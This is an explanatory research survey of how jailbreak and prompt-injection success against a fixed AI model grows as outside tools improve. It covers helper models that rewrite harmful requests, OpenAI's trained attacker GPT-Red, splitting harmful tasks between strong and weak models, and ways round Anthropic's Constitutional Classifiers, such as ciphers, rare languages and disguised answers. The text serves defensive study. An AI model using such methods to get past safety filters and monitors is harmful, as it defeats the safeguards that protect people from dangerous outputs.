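Song and colleagues tested their degraded images with an outside program, PaddleOCR, which read 67.7% of characters and 65.9% of words correctly. They took this as evidence that the text was still legible. But all ten models read more of the text than PaddleOCR did, so a developer's filter built on PaddleOCR would have missed about a third of the text it was supposed to check.

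The two percentages also imply that the program read some stretches of text almost perfectly and others hardly at all. If its errors had fallen on characters at random, it would have got only about 14% of five-letter words right (0.677⁵), but it got nearly two thirds of words right. A classifier working from its output would often have had either most of a request or very little of it.

Suppose the target model would answer a share *m* of harmful images, the filter's reader can read a share *r* of them, and the classifier flags a share *c* of the texts it receives. Then

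attack success rate = *m* × (1 − *r* × *c*).

In an invented example, better recognition software raises *r* from 0.66 to 0.95. Attack success then falls by about 16% with a classifier that flags 40% of harmful texts, as in Gong and colleagues' test, and by about 64% with one that flags 90%. The true gain would be smaller, because images the software misreads are often hard for the target model to read too. Still, if classifiers have improved since 2023, better recognition software reduces attack success much more now than it did then.

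An attacker gains much less from the same software. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a model that can reliably put text into the images it makes, so it could give a harmful answer as a picture. The attacker can read a clear picture without software, so the software only saves typing. Even for someone who needs it, cutting its error rate from 4% to 2.6% would recover only about 1.5% more text. Recognition software can also matter here for a developer, because *TYPO* (2026) found that filters that judge the picture as a whole mostly miss text in generated images.

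Better text-recognition software is an outside tool that can make a model safer, but only once the developer installs it. Attackers, by contrast, can use a better translator the day it comes out. Installing the recognition software changes the safeguards, so the model is no longer strictly fixed, even though its weights are the same. People who run a downloaded model can leave the filter out.

None of these studies compared old and new text-reading software while keeping the model the same. That experiment would be easy to run on Song and colleagues' images, using the same classifier throughout and including harmless images.

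A filter must not only read the text in an image but also avoid blocking harmless images. In *DIVA* (2026), EasyOCR found the harmful keyword in every image of a sample. But the keywords included "beat" and "gun", and a filter that blocked every image containing such words would block many harmless ones. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes a more selective defence for body-worn cameras, in which a language model scores each piece of recognised text and the system blurs only the risky pieces.

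A developer can also give the image directly to a classifier without first extracting its text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) notes that OpenAI's moderation service accepts images. However, *SafeVision* (2025) describes large vision models as too slow and expensive for screening images at scale, and reports that small ones often did worse than traditional classifiers. A small, accurate text reader may therefore still be useful.

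### Accuracy and price in 2025 and 2026

Recognition software has improved quickly, according to the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) from Alibaba. The report compares programs by edit distance, roughly the share of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the output. On a standard set of document pages, PaddleOCR-VL, from 2025, scored 4.0%. OvisOCR2, from July 2026, scored 2.5%, and OvisOCR3, from October, scored 2.6%.

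Software reads text less accurately when image quality is poor. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 systems on the same 1,475 pages in clean, digitally degraded and real-world versions, the last including phone photos and compressed screenshots. On a 100-point score covering text, formulas and tables, general vision models lost an average of 9.3 points between the clean and real-world versions, while specialist systems that read in several stages lost 14.2. A filter built on such a specialist system would tend to fall further behind the model it protects as images get worse.

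The newest reader has narrowed that gap:

| Reader | Released | Clean pages | Real-world versions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | September 2025 | 74.9 | 59.2 | 15.8 |
| OvisOCR2 | July 2026 | 81.5 | 66.5 | 15.0 |
| OvisOCR3 | October 2026 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 7.8 |

OvisOCR3 also reads non-Latin scripts much better than OvisOCR2. On a multilingual test, OvisOCR2 scored 23.7 points lower on non-Latin documents than on Latin ones, while OvisOCR3 scored only 1.5 points lower. A filter needs this ability to catch a request that someone has translated and then turned into an image.

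Prices have not fallen in the same way. Mistral AI's *OCR* (2025) lists the company's May 2025 service at $1 per 1,000 pages. The company's newer OCR 4 costs $4, or $2 for pages processed in batches, though batch processing would probably be too slow for a live chatbot. At $4, screening a million images costs $4,000. But OvisOCR3, one of the most accurate readers, is free to download and, at 0.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware, so a developer pays only for the computing.

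## Paraphrasing models: a curve that predicts success against a fixed target

Researchers have rarely measured how attack success changes as translators, speech synthesisers or text readers improve, but they have measured it for helper models. Panfilov and colleagues paired helpers of varying strength with 29 target models, making more than 500 pairs. The helpers used four published methods to rewrite 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts got a harmful answer.

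The helpers' success rose almost in a straight line with their general capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the helper.

Success also correlated with high scores on the exam's social-science questions. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that companies should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are, because those abilities make a model a better attacker. Their explanation is plausible, since much of a helper's work resembles persuasion. But models that do well in social science usually do well in other subjects too, so the correlation is weak evidence that persuasion matters more than general ability.

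### The capability-gap formula

A straight line can't continue forever, because no success rate can exceed 100%. To predict the result for a particular pair, Panfilov and colleagues therefore converted scores and success rates to logits. The logit of a share *s* is

logit(*s*) = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The part in brackets is the odds. A model that gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is ln 4, or 1.39. A score of 50% has a logit of zero, and lower scores have negative logits.

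Logits spread out the scores near the top of the scale, where each percentage point represents a larger share of the remaining errors. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors and raises its logit by 0.75, while going from 50% to 55% raises it by only 0.20.

In the formula, the capability gap is the helper's logit minus the target's, rather than the difference between their raw scores. Then

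logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*.

The median fit across the targets has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. If the helper and the target are equally capable, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by *e*<sup>1.73</sup>, or about 5.6.

Suppose the target scores 0.70 on the exam, which is a logit of 0.85. The table shows the predictions for four helpers.

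| Helper's score | Helper's logit | Gap | *k* × gap + *b* | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.85 | −2.26 | 9% |
| 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.41 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.00 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 54% |

The strongest helper in the study scored about 0.62, so the last two rows extend the curve to stronger helpers than Panfilov and colleagues tested. Such helpers are easy to get. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and reported a score of 84% on the same exam. Teams run the exam in different ways, so the two scores may not be comparable, but open models have very probably passed the tested range. No published study seems to have checked whether the curve still holds above that range.

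The formula also predicts that, with the helper still at 0.62, replacing a target that scores 0.70 with one that scores 0.80 would cut success from 20% to 9%. If helpers and targets improved equally fast, measured in logits, predicted success would stay the same. A company could therefore keep success from rising by upgrading its chatbot as fast as helpers improve, but a fixed model would become less safe with every better helper.

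### Fitting the curve to one model

For a fixed target, the target's part of the gap never changes, so the formula reduces to

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × logit(helper's score) + *c*,

where *c* equals *b* − *k* × logit(target's score). In the example above, *c* is −2.26. But a developer does not have to calculate *c* from an exam score. It can attack its own model with several helpers, plot the results and fit the line directly.

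MMLU-Pro scores are a poor guide to how well some models resist attack. Panfilov and colleagues found that some early Llama models stayed robust against helpers that, according to the trend, should have beaten them easily. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and a developer can add a lot of refusal training without improving either. The general formula would have greatly underestimated the safety of those Llama models.

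A line fitted to one model gives very uncertain predictions when the tests are small. Suppose a developer runs 50 requests with each of two helpers. The helper that scores 0.50 succeeds on two requests, and the one that scores 0.62 succeeds on six. Extending the line to a helper that scores 0.80 gives a predicted success rate of 54%. If the weaker helper had succeeded on three requests instead of two, the prediction would be 35%. A developer would need many more requests, or many more helpers, before relying on the prediction.

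The limit of 25 attempts also affects the result. If attempts were independent, a helper that succeeds on 20% of requests in 25 attempts would succeed on 59% in 100. That gain is larger than the one predicted from switching to a helper that scores 0.80. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests fail every time, so the true gain would be smaller. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success grows slowly with the number of samples for ordinary requests, but can grow exponentially when the attacker adds an adversarial instruction. A value of *b* measured at 25 attempts therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who can make more attempts.

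Finally, the curve is a correlation across different models. The stronger helpers probably also differed from the weaker ones in size, age and training data, and any of these could have made them better attackers. This may not matter much for a forecast, since future helpers will probably differ from today's in the same ways. It matters more if someone uses the exam score to decide which new models are dangerous, because a developer could raise a model's score without making it better at attacking, or the reverse.

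The basic pattern still supports Panfilov and colleagues' advice to retest deployed systems when a much stronger open model appears. Open models matter most because, as Jones and colleagues note, they often have weaker refusal training, which further training can remove. A hosted model may refuse to write attacks.

### When the helper could answer the request itself

Success rates on the curve are highest where the helper is more capable than the target, but there an attacker who wants dangerous information may not need the target at all. A helper that scores 0.80 and will rewrite a harmful request would probably answer it too, and its answer would tend to be better than one from a target that scores 0.70. The attack would succeed against that target 54% of the time, but the target could provide almost no uplift.

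The curve is more worrying where the helper is weaker than the target. A helper that scores 0.62 is predicted to get harmful answers to 20% of requests from a target that scores 0.70, and those answers may be beyond what the helper could write. As open models improve, they get better at attacking an old target, but its answers add less to what they can already do. The uplift from a fixed model could therefore rise for a while and then fall, even if the attack success rate keeps rising. Nobody has measured this, and the exam scores are too crude to locate the turning point.

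A stronger helper is still useful when the attacker wants something from the target that the helper can't provide. The target might know something the helper doesn't, perhaps because its developer trained it on specialised data. It might also have access that other models lack, such as to a company's files or a customer's email account.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker for this second kind of case, a language model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. Its main task is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, but nearly all the published results concern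 prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about requests for dangerous information.

OpenAI trained the attacker from GPT-5.5 against a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when a defender did something it should not, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones.

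Before this training, Wallace and colleagues measured how success depends on the number of queries. They had an internal model with no refusal training attack a GPT-5-series model, either in separate attempts or in the same number of sequential attempts, where it could study each result before trying again. Success rose with the number of queries in both cases, but it rose faster when the attacker could learn from its failures, especially with many queries. An attacker's success therefore depends on how well it uses feedback as well as on how many attempts it is allowed.

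Wallace and colleagues came close to testing what happens to a fixed model as a helper improves. They saved copies of the attacker and defender at successive points during training and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every saved defender. Each saved defender was fixed, so success rose because the attacker had improved. The defender was a small model, and the tests measured whether it would keep to its developer's instructions. The experiment is still better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of unrelated models, because all the attackers were versions of the same model.

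Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good mainly against that defender and did worse against others. OpenAI avoided this because it wanted an attacker that works on many models. But someone targeting only one old model doesn't need the attacker to work on any others. Such specialisation would be easiest against a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can limit the number of queries or ban the user's account.

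Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it started from. Both attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, with three runs each. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios. On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding working attacks as it used more computing power.

This comparison shows a limit of the capability-gap curve. OpenAI mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve its other abilities, so GPT-Red probably scores close to GPT-5.5 on a general exam. The curve would then predict about the same success for both. A developer who watches only general benchmarks could miss a helper that someone has trained specifically to attack.

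Few people could train a helper like GPT-Red at this scale. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, the stage that follows a model's main training on text. But a helper without this special training can still be effective. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human attackers when it wrote a single attack without feedback. It did better when it could query the target first, and GPT-Red did better still.

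An attacker may not need many queries to the real system if they can practise on a copy. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut a price, order a new item and cancel another customer's order. Limiting queries to the live service doesn't prevent this kind of practice.

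### Newer targets and older ones

GPT-Red succeeded much less often against newer OpenAI models. In the contest scenarios, its success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The test left out the protections that OpenAI runs outside the model, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks by GPT-Red, so the model may be safer against that attacker than against one with a different style. The company partly checked for this by leaving some strong attacks, scenarios and whole areas of work out of the training. In tests on what was left out, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks, a large improvement for attacks it had never seen but far short of its result in the contest scenarios.

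Older models do not get this benefit. When Wallace and colleagues replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks against GPT models that GPT-Red had not trained on, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. As with translation, most of the protection comes from moving to a new model, and anyone who keeps an old one faces attacks developed against stronger models.

Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared attackers' and defenders' use of computing power more generally. They found that attack success rises smoothly with the computing power an attacker uses, even against models trained to resist attacks. In all the models they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did, though the researchers think larger models with such training might eventually give defenders the advantage. That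 would help only developers who continue training, because the developer of a fixed model no longer adds computing power to its defence, while attackers can use as much as they like.

### Splitting a task between two models

All these attacks have to get the target to accept something it should have rejected. Jones and colleagues avoided this by giving the strong model only the harmless part of each task and giving the rest to a weaker model. In some of their experiments a person decided in advance how to divide the task, and in others the weak model did.

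The largest experiment had 300 tasks, each to write a program with a deliberate security flaw. The tasks came from 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The table shows each weak model's success rate alone, using the better of two approaches, and when working with one of three versions of Claude 3. Haiku is the smallest version and Opus is the largest.

| Weak model | Alone | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus | Gain from Opus (points) |
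|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Working alone, Opus and Sonnet never succeeded, and Haiku succeeded at most 3% of the time. These three models almost always refused, while the weak models almost always answered but often wrote code that didn't do the task. Combining a strong model with a weak one made up for both the refusals and the faulty code.

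With Opus as the fixed target, replacing Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 70B raised the success rate from 4% to 43%. Jones and colleagues conclude that success grows as either model improves. Their results broadly support this, but Llama 2 7B did better than the larger 13B version, and Mixtral did worse than Mistral in every combination, even though it was slightly better alone.

The choice of strong model mattered much less. Averaged over the five weak models, the success rate was 27.5% with Opus and 23.7% with Haiku, the smallest of the three. A company that withheld Opus but released Haiku would have prevented little of this misuse.

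Of the measurements in these experiments, the last column comes closest to measuring uplift, because it subtracts what the weak model could do without Opus. The gain is largest for Llama 2 70B, which could do almost nothing alone but did much better with Opus's work. For Mixtral, the gain is only 6.0 points, small enough to be chance. A better helper can therefore raise the combined success rate while relying less on the target, just as a strong open model may not need to jailbreak a weaker one.

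Harder tasks may delay that point. Jones and colleagues also tested 130 hacking tasks that each required a complete program. Mixtral succeeded on 10.8% of them alone and 21.5% with Opus, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 2.3% alone and 5.4% with Opus. Mixtral, the stronger helper, therefore gained more from Opus (10.7 points) than Mistral 7B did (3.1 points).

The pattern also appeared with images. The researchers paired OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, which refuses to make nude images, with Stable Diffusion, an older open model that produces them badly. On three sets of 100 requests, Stable Diffusion alone succeeded at most 4%, 2% and 12% of the time, while the two together succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time. The researchers graded these images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one.

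In another experiment, Mistral 7B and Opus wrote tweets meant to lower people's opinion of a politician. Combining the models improved success by 5% when the tweets had to work on one person and by 33% when they had to work on two people at once. This is the weakest of the experiments because GPT-4 stood in for real readers.

The code results also depend on GPT-4, which judged whether each program worked and contained the intended flaw. Some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without a language model's help. If GPT-4 favours polished code, it could have scored the combinations too highly, since the strong model wrote most of each program. This bias is very unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%, but the exact rates are less reliable than the image results.

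All these models are now old. Current open models write much better code than Llama 2 70B, so they would need less help with the same tasks. Today, an attacker would gain from combining models only on tasks that are still too hard for the best open model, and these experiments include no such tasks.

### Why stronger refusals don't help

Developers usually respond to jailbreaks with better refusal training, and similar training against prompt injection can work well, as it did with GPT-5.6. Refusal training doesn't help against split tasks, because the strong model receives no harmful request to refuse. In the four-factor chain, the chance of passage is already close to 1. Success depends on how well the helper can divide the task and put the pieces back together, and both abilities can improve while the target stays the same. Jones and colleagues point out that the risk would remain even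 for a model that nobody could jailbreak.

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about information. It argues that a model that resists adversarial prompts can still be unsafe, because some questions have both innocent and harmful uses, and a person can infer dangerous facts from answers that look safe.

Jones and colleagues call tests of single models inadequate, but a developer can still test for split tasks by measuring how much its model adds to the best open helper available. Acting on the result is harder. In their experiment, for example, the programming problems were at the level of an advanced class, and Claude could have avoided helping only by refusing to solve them for everyone.

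## Constitutional Classifiers: the same tools used for defence

Developers can use translators and paraphrasers too. Anthropic uses them to train its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first version works. These filters screen for help with weapons of mass destruction, while Claude's refusal training handles most other misuse. The classifiers covered only biological weapons when Anthropic first deployed them on its strongest model, Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

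### From written rules to training data

The process starts with a "constitution", which lists in ordinary English what the classifiers should block and allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, so that the classifiers learn to detect chemical-weapons content rather than anything that sounds bad.

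A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every item on both lists. Other software translates these examples, paraphrases them, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. A translated example keeps the original's label, so one harmful request can produce many labelled examples without anyone grading them. The researchers add harmless conversations from contractors and train a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

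This reduces mismatched generalisation, because the classifier sees formats in training that refusal training may have missed. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when the training data included more kinds of variation. They didn't test whether a better translator produces a better classifier. It probably does, because a request garbled in translation may no longer be harmful, and the classifier would then be trained on a wrong label.

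### How the two classifiers work together

The input classifier reads the whole request before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token *t*, it gives a score *s*ₜ, its estimate that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts off the answer at the first token where

*s*ₜ > *τ*,

with *τ* a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers. Because the user sees the answer as it appears, the classifier can also act too late. In a test with 10,000 attacks, this happened 117 times.

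Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts that human testers had written to attack an early prototype. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model without refusal training, and 14% against one with it. The input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. All these rates are low partly because the testers had often changed questions so much that even an unguarded model no longer gave a harmful answer.

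### Two versions with different results

The best-known results come from two different systems.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku (smaller) |
| Test | 183 active testers, over 3,000 hours | About 10,000 automated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
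| Added computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% |

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused nearly half of all traffic, which made it unusable. The later version was practical, but the paper's tests of it used only automated attacks.

Anthropic offered the prototype's testers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions. They submitted 113 reports. In none of them did the model answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though in nine it did so for more than six. In many of the best reports, testers had reworded the question to seem more innocent, or prompted very long answers that scored well with the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, which can also happen when a helper model rewrites a question.

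The 86% is the success rate of unusually strong attacks, not typical jailbreaks. The researchers combined known techniques and dropped any attack that failed even on a model without refusal training. The fall to 4.4% is still impressive.

The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. Chemists would notice the classifiers more. The classifiers blocked 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions and 3.4% of ordinary chemistry conversations, on top of the 3.6% of those conversations that Claude refused by itself. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough to classify chemistry accurately.

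### Why checking the answer matters

A new transformation tool can let an attacker put a request in a form the input classifier wasn't trained on. But however the attacker disguises the request, a harmful answer must still appear in some form. If someone asks in Wolof and the model answers in English, the output classifier only has to work in English.

Sharma and colleagues' results support this. They tested the classifiers on attacks that used transformations missing from the training data, and the output classifiers did better on these than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the answers were not necessarily unusual even though the requests were new. They also suggest that the unfamiliar disguises tended to make the model's answers worse, which may have made them look more suspicious. Disguised answers weaken output classifiers, and some of the most successful attacks in a later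 public challenge used them.

Checking outputs also takes little compute. In a sample of real traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average output about 600. Both classifiers in the later version were the same size, so the input classifier must have accounted for about 97% of the added compute.

### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, gives the results. Over seven days, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Four participants got all eight answers, none of them within the first five days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case, and paid the four $55,000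 in total.

Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, so the challenge tested a strictly fixed model. The defence failed within a week without any notable improvement in outside tools, because participants had time to learn what worked. They also had an advantage over real criminals, since they learned from an automated grader when an answer was good enough.

The successful attacks took a lot of work and produced incomplete answers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Passing answers scored an average of 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. Participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so they could probably have got more detailed answers.

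Missing detail matters because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best prototype tester, they assume that an attacker gets a full answer for 60% of steps and a half-detailed one for the rest. The chance of completing *N* steps is then

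(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5)^*N* = 0.77^*N*,

compared with 0.95^*N* without safeguards. For ten steps, that is 7% compared with 60%. For fifty, it is about 0.0002% compared with 8%. The real benefit is probably much smaller, because a person whose attempt fails can ask again and correct the mistake. The researchers present the model only as an illustration.

### The successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses less compute and is harder to bypass. They first replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. An answer that looks harmless alone may be clearly harmful when read with the question. This classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so they added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the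 larger classifier.

In the final system, the first stage is a probe that reads the activations of the model it protects. The model has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, expressed as logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

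Suppose the probe puts the chance of harm at 88% (a logit of 2) and the classifier puts it at 27% (a logit of −1). The final score is a logit of 0.65, or about 66%. Combining the scores helped because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid testers to attack four systems. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

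| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. It has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but that rate is based on one successful attack, which is too few for a reliable ranking. If the first and last systems were equally strong, the last would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The evidence is better for the newer designs as a group, which had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a result that good only about 4.5% of the time. The comparison is also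 inexact because the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed some questions and rewards between tests.

The savings are much clearer. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company also reports 87% fewer refusals than with the original classifiers, but this compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third.

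Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paid testers had found none, so their failure to break the final system doesn't mean a better-equipped attacker would also fail.

### When the model understands more than the classifier

A classifier has to use little enough compute to run on every conversation, so it is usually smaller than the model it monitors. The model may understand a request that the classifier can't read. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 can read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5, the basis of the final system's second stage, cannot.

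A classifier can block a cipher without being able to read it. Anthropic trained the first input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the code concealed. This approach would work badly for languages, because a classifier that blocked everything it couldn't read would shut out people who speak less common ones. Training on translated examples helps, but probably not much if the underlying model is weak in that language.

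Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks and performed better on unfamiliar inputs. In 2025 Anthropic planned to move its classifiers to more capable models. It also runs stronger classifiers on stored conversations, where speed matters less, though these can't stop an answer the user has already received.

The probe offers another solution because it uses the protected model's internal representation of the request. But it can detect harm only if the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. In the small open models that Ifebi and colleagues studied, activations in the later layers hardly differed between the two in Yoruba and Zulu. Claude may do better, and Anthropic's probe reads every layer, but no published result gives the probe's accuracy by language. A miss would be serious because the second stage checks only the exchanges that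 the probe flags.

Anthropic has since had Claude give a short safety assessment of its own conversation after each response, as described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). With Claude Fable 5, these assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. Because the same model writes both the response and the assessment, the assessor can read whatever the model can read, but an input that misleads the model may also distort its assessment. The assessment also comes too late to block the answer, so it is more useful for finding misuse that other methods missed and for improving the classifiers.

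### Repairing the classifier without changing the model

A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model's weights. If a new translator makes another language easy to use, the developer can translate the classifier's training examples with the same tool and train the classifier on the results.

Anthropic tested this kind of repair on about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's testers, divided by date. A language model wrote variations on the earlier attacks, and the researchers trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and another hour or two to evaluate, though deployment could take days. It also blocked more harmless questions, and its error rate on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

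The later attacks came from the same testing programme, so many probably resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of retraining helps less against unfamiliar attacks. A new kind of tool might therefore take longer to defend against than a new language or a better paraphraser.

Repair also begins only after somebody notices the problem. Anthropic relies on bounties, monitoring and reports from outside firms to detect problems. In May 2025 it expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It has not published a measured figure to compare with this forecast.

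Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier, after a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

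The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better classifier, and a company that hosts the model can install it for its customers, but a person who has downloaded the model and wants harmful answers will run it without the classifier. Similarly, Anthropic treats theft of Claude's weights as a threat because a thief could run the model without its classifiers.

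## How developers can watch for tool progress, and what they have promised

Whether a developer notices that better tools have made attacks easier depends partly on what it has promised to check after releasing a model.

Many of these promises are in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies explain how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Twenty companies have agreed to publish one and twelve have done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

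*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The assessment notes that new attack methods can make better safeguards necessary even if a model's capabilities stay the same. Stelling and colleagues want companies to handle this with pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator tracks how large a danger is, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the company must bring the control indicator up to a matching level.

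The attack success rate of the latest tools against an old model would be a sensible indicator of this kind. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and without such a limit, a company isn't obliged to act when the success rate rises from 10% to 15%. These scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

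### What sets off a new check

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report is to cover every model the company offers to the public and how well its safeguards work. An old model that is still on sale should therefore be reassessed at least twice a year.

Between reports, the policy requires an extra analysis only if Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A much better translation tool from another company would not require one. Anthropic's bounties and monitoring could still reveal any resulting safety problem before the next report, but the company says it cannot make guarantees about "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

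The policy also commits the developer to classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. This could mean that they stop as large a share of today's attacks as the originals stopped in 2025, or only that they stop as large a share as the originals would stop today. If tools improve, the second reading is a much weaker promise.

The interval between checks also matters. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. After finishing one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). If a tool improves at a random moment, the average wait for the next scheduled test is half the interval, so the change raised that wait from about six weeks to three months. Better tests may justify the longer wait, but the wait makes checks after major tool releases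 more valuable.

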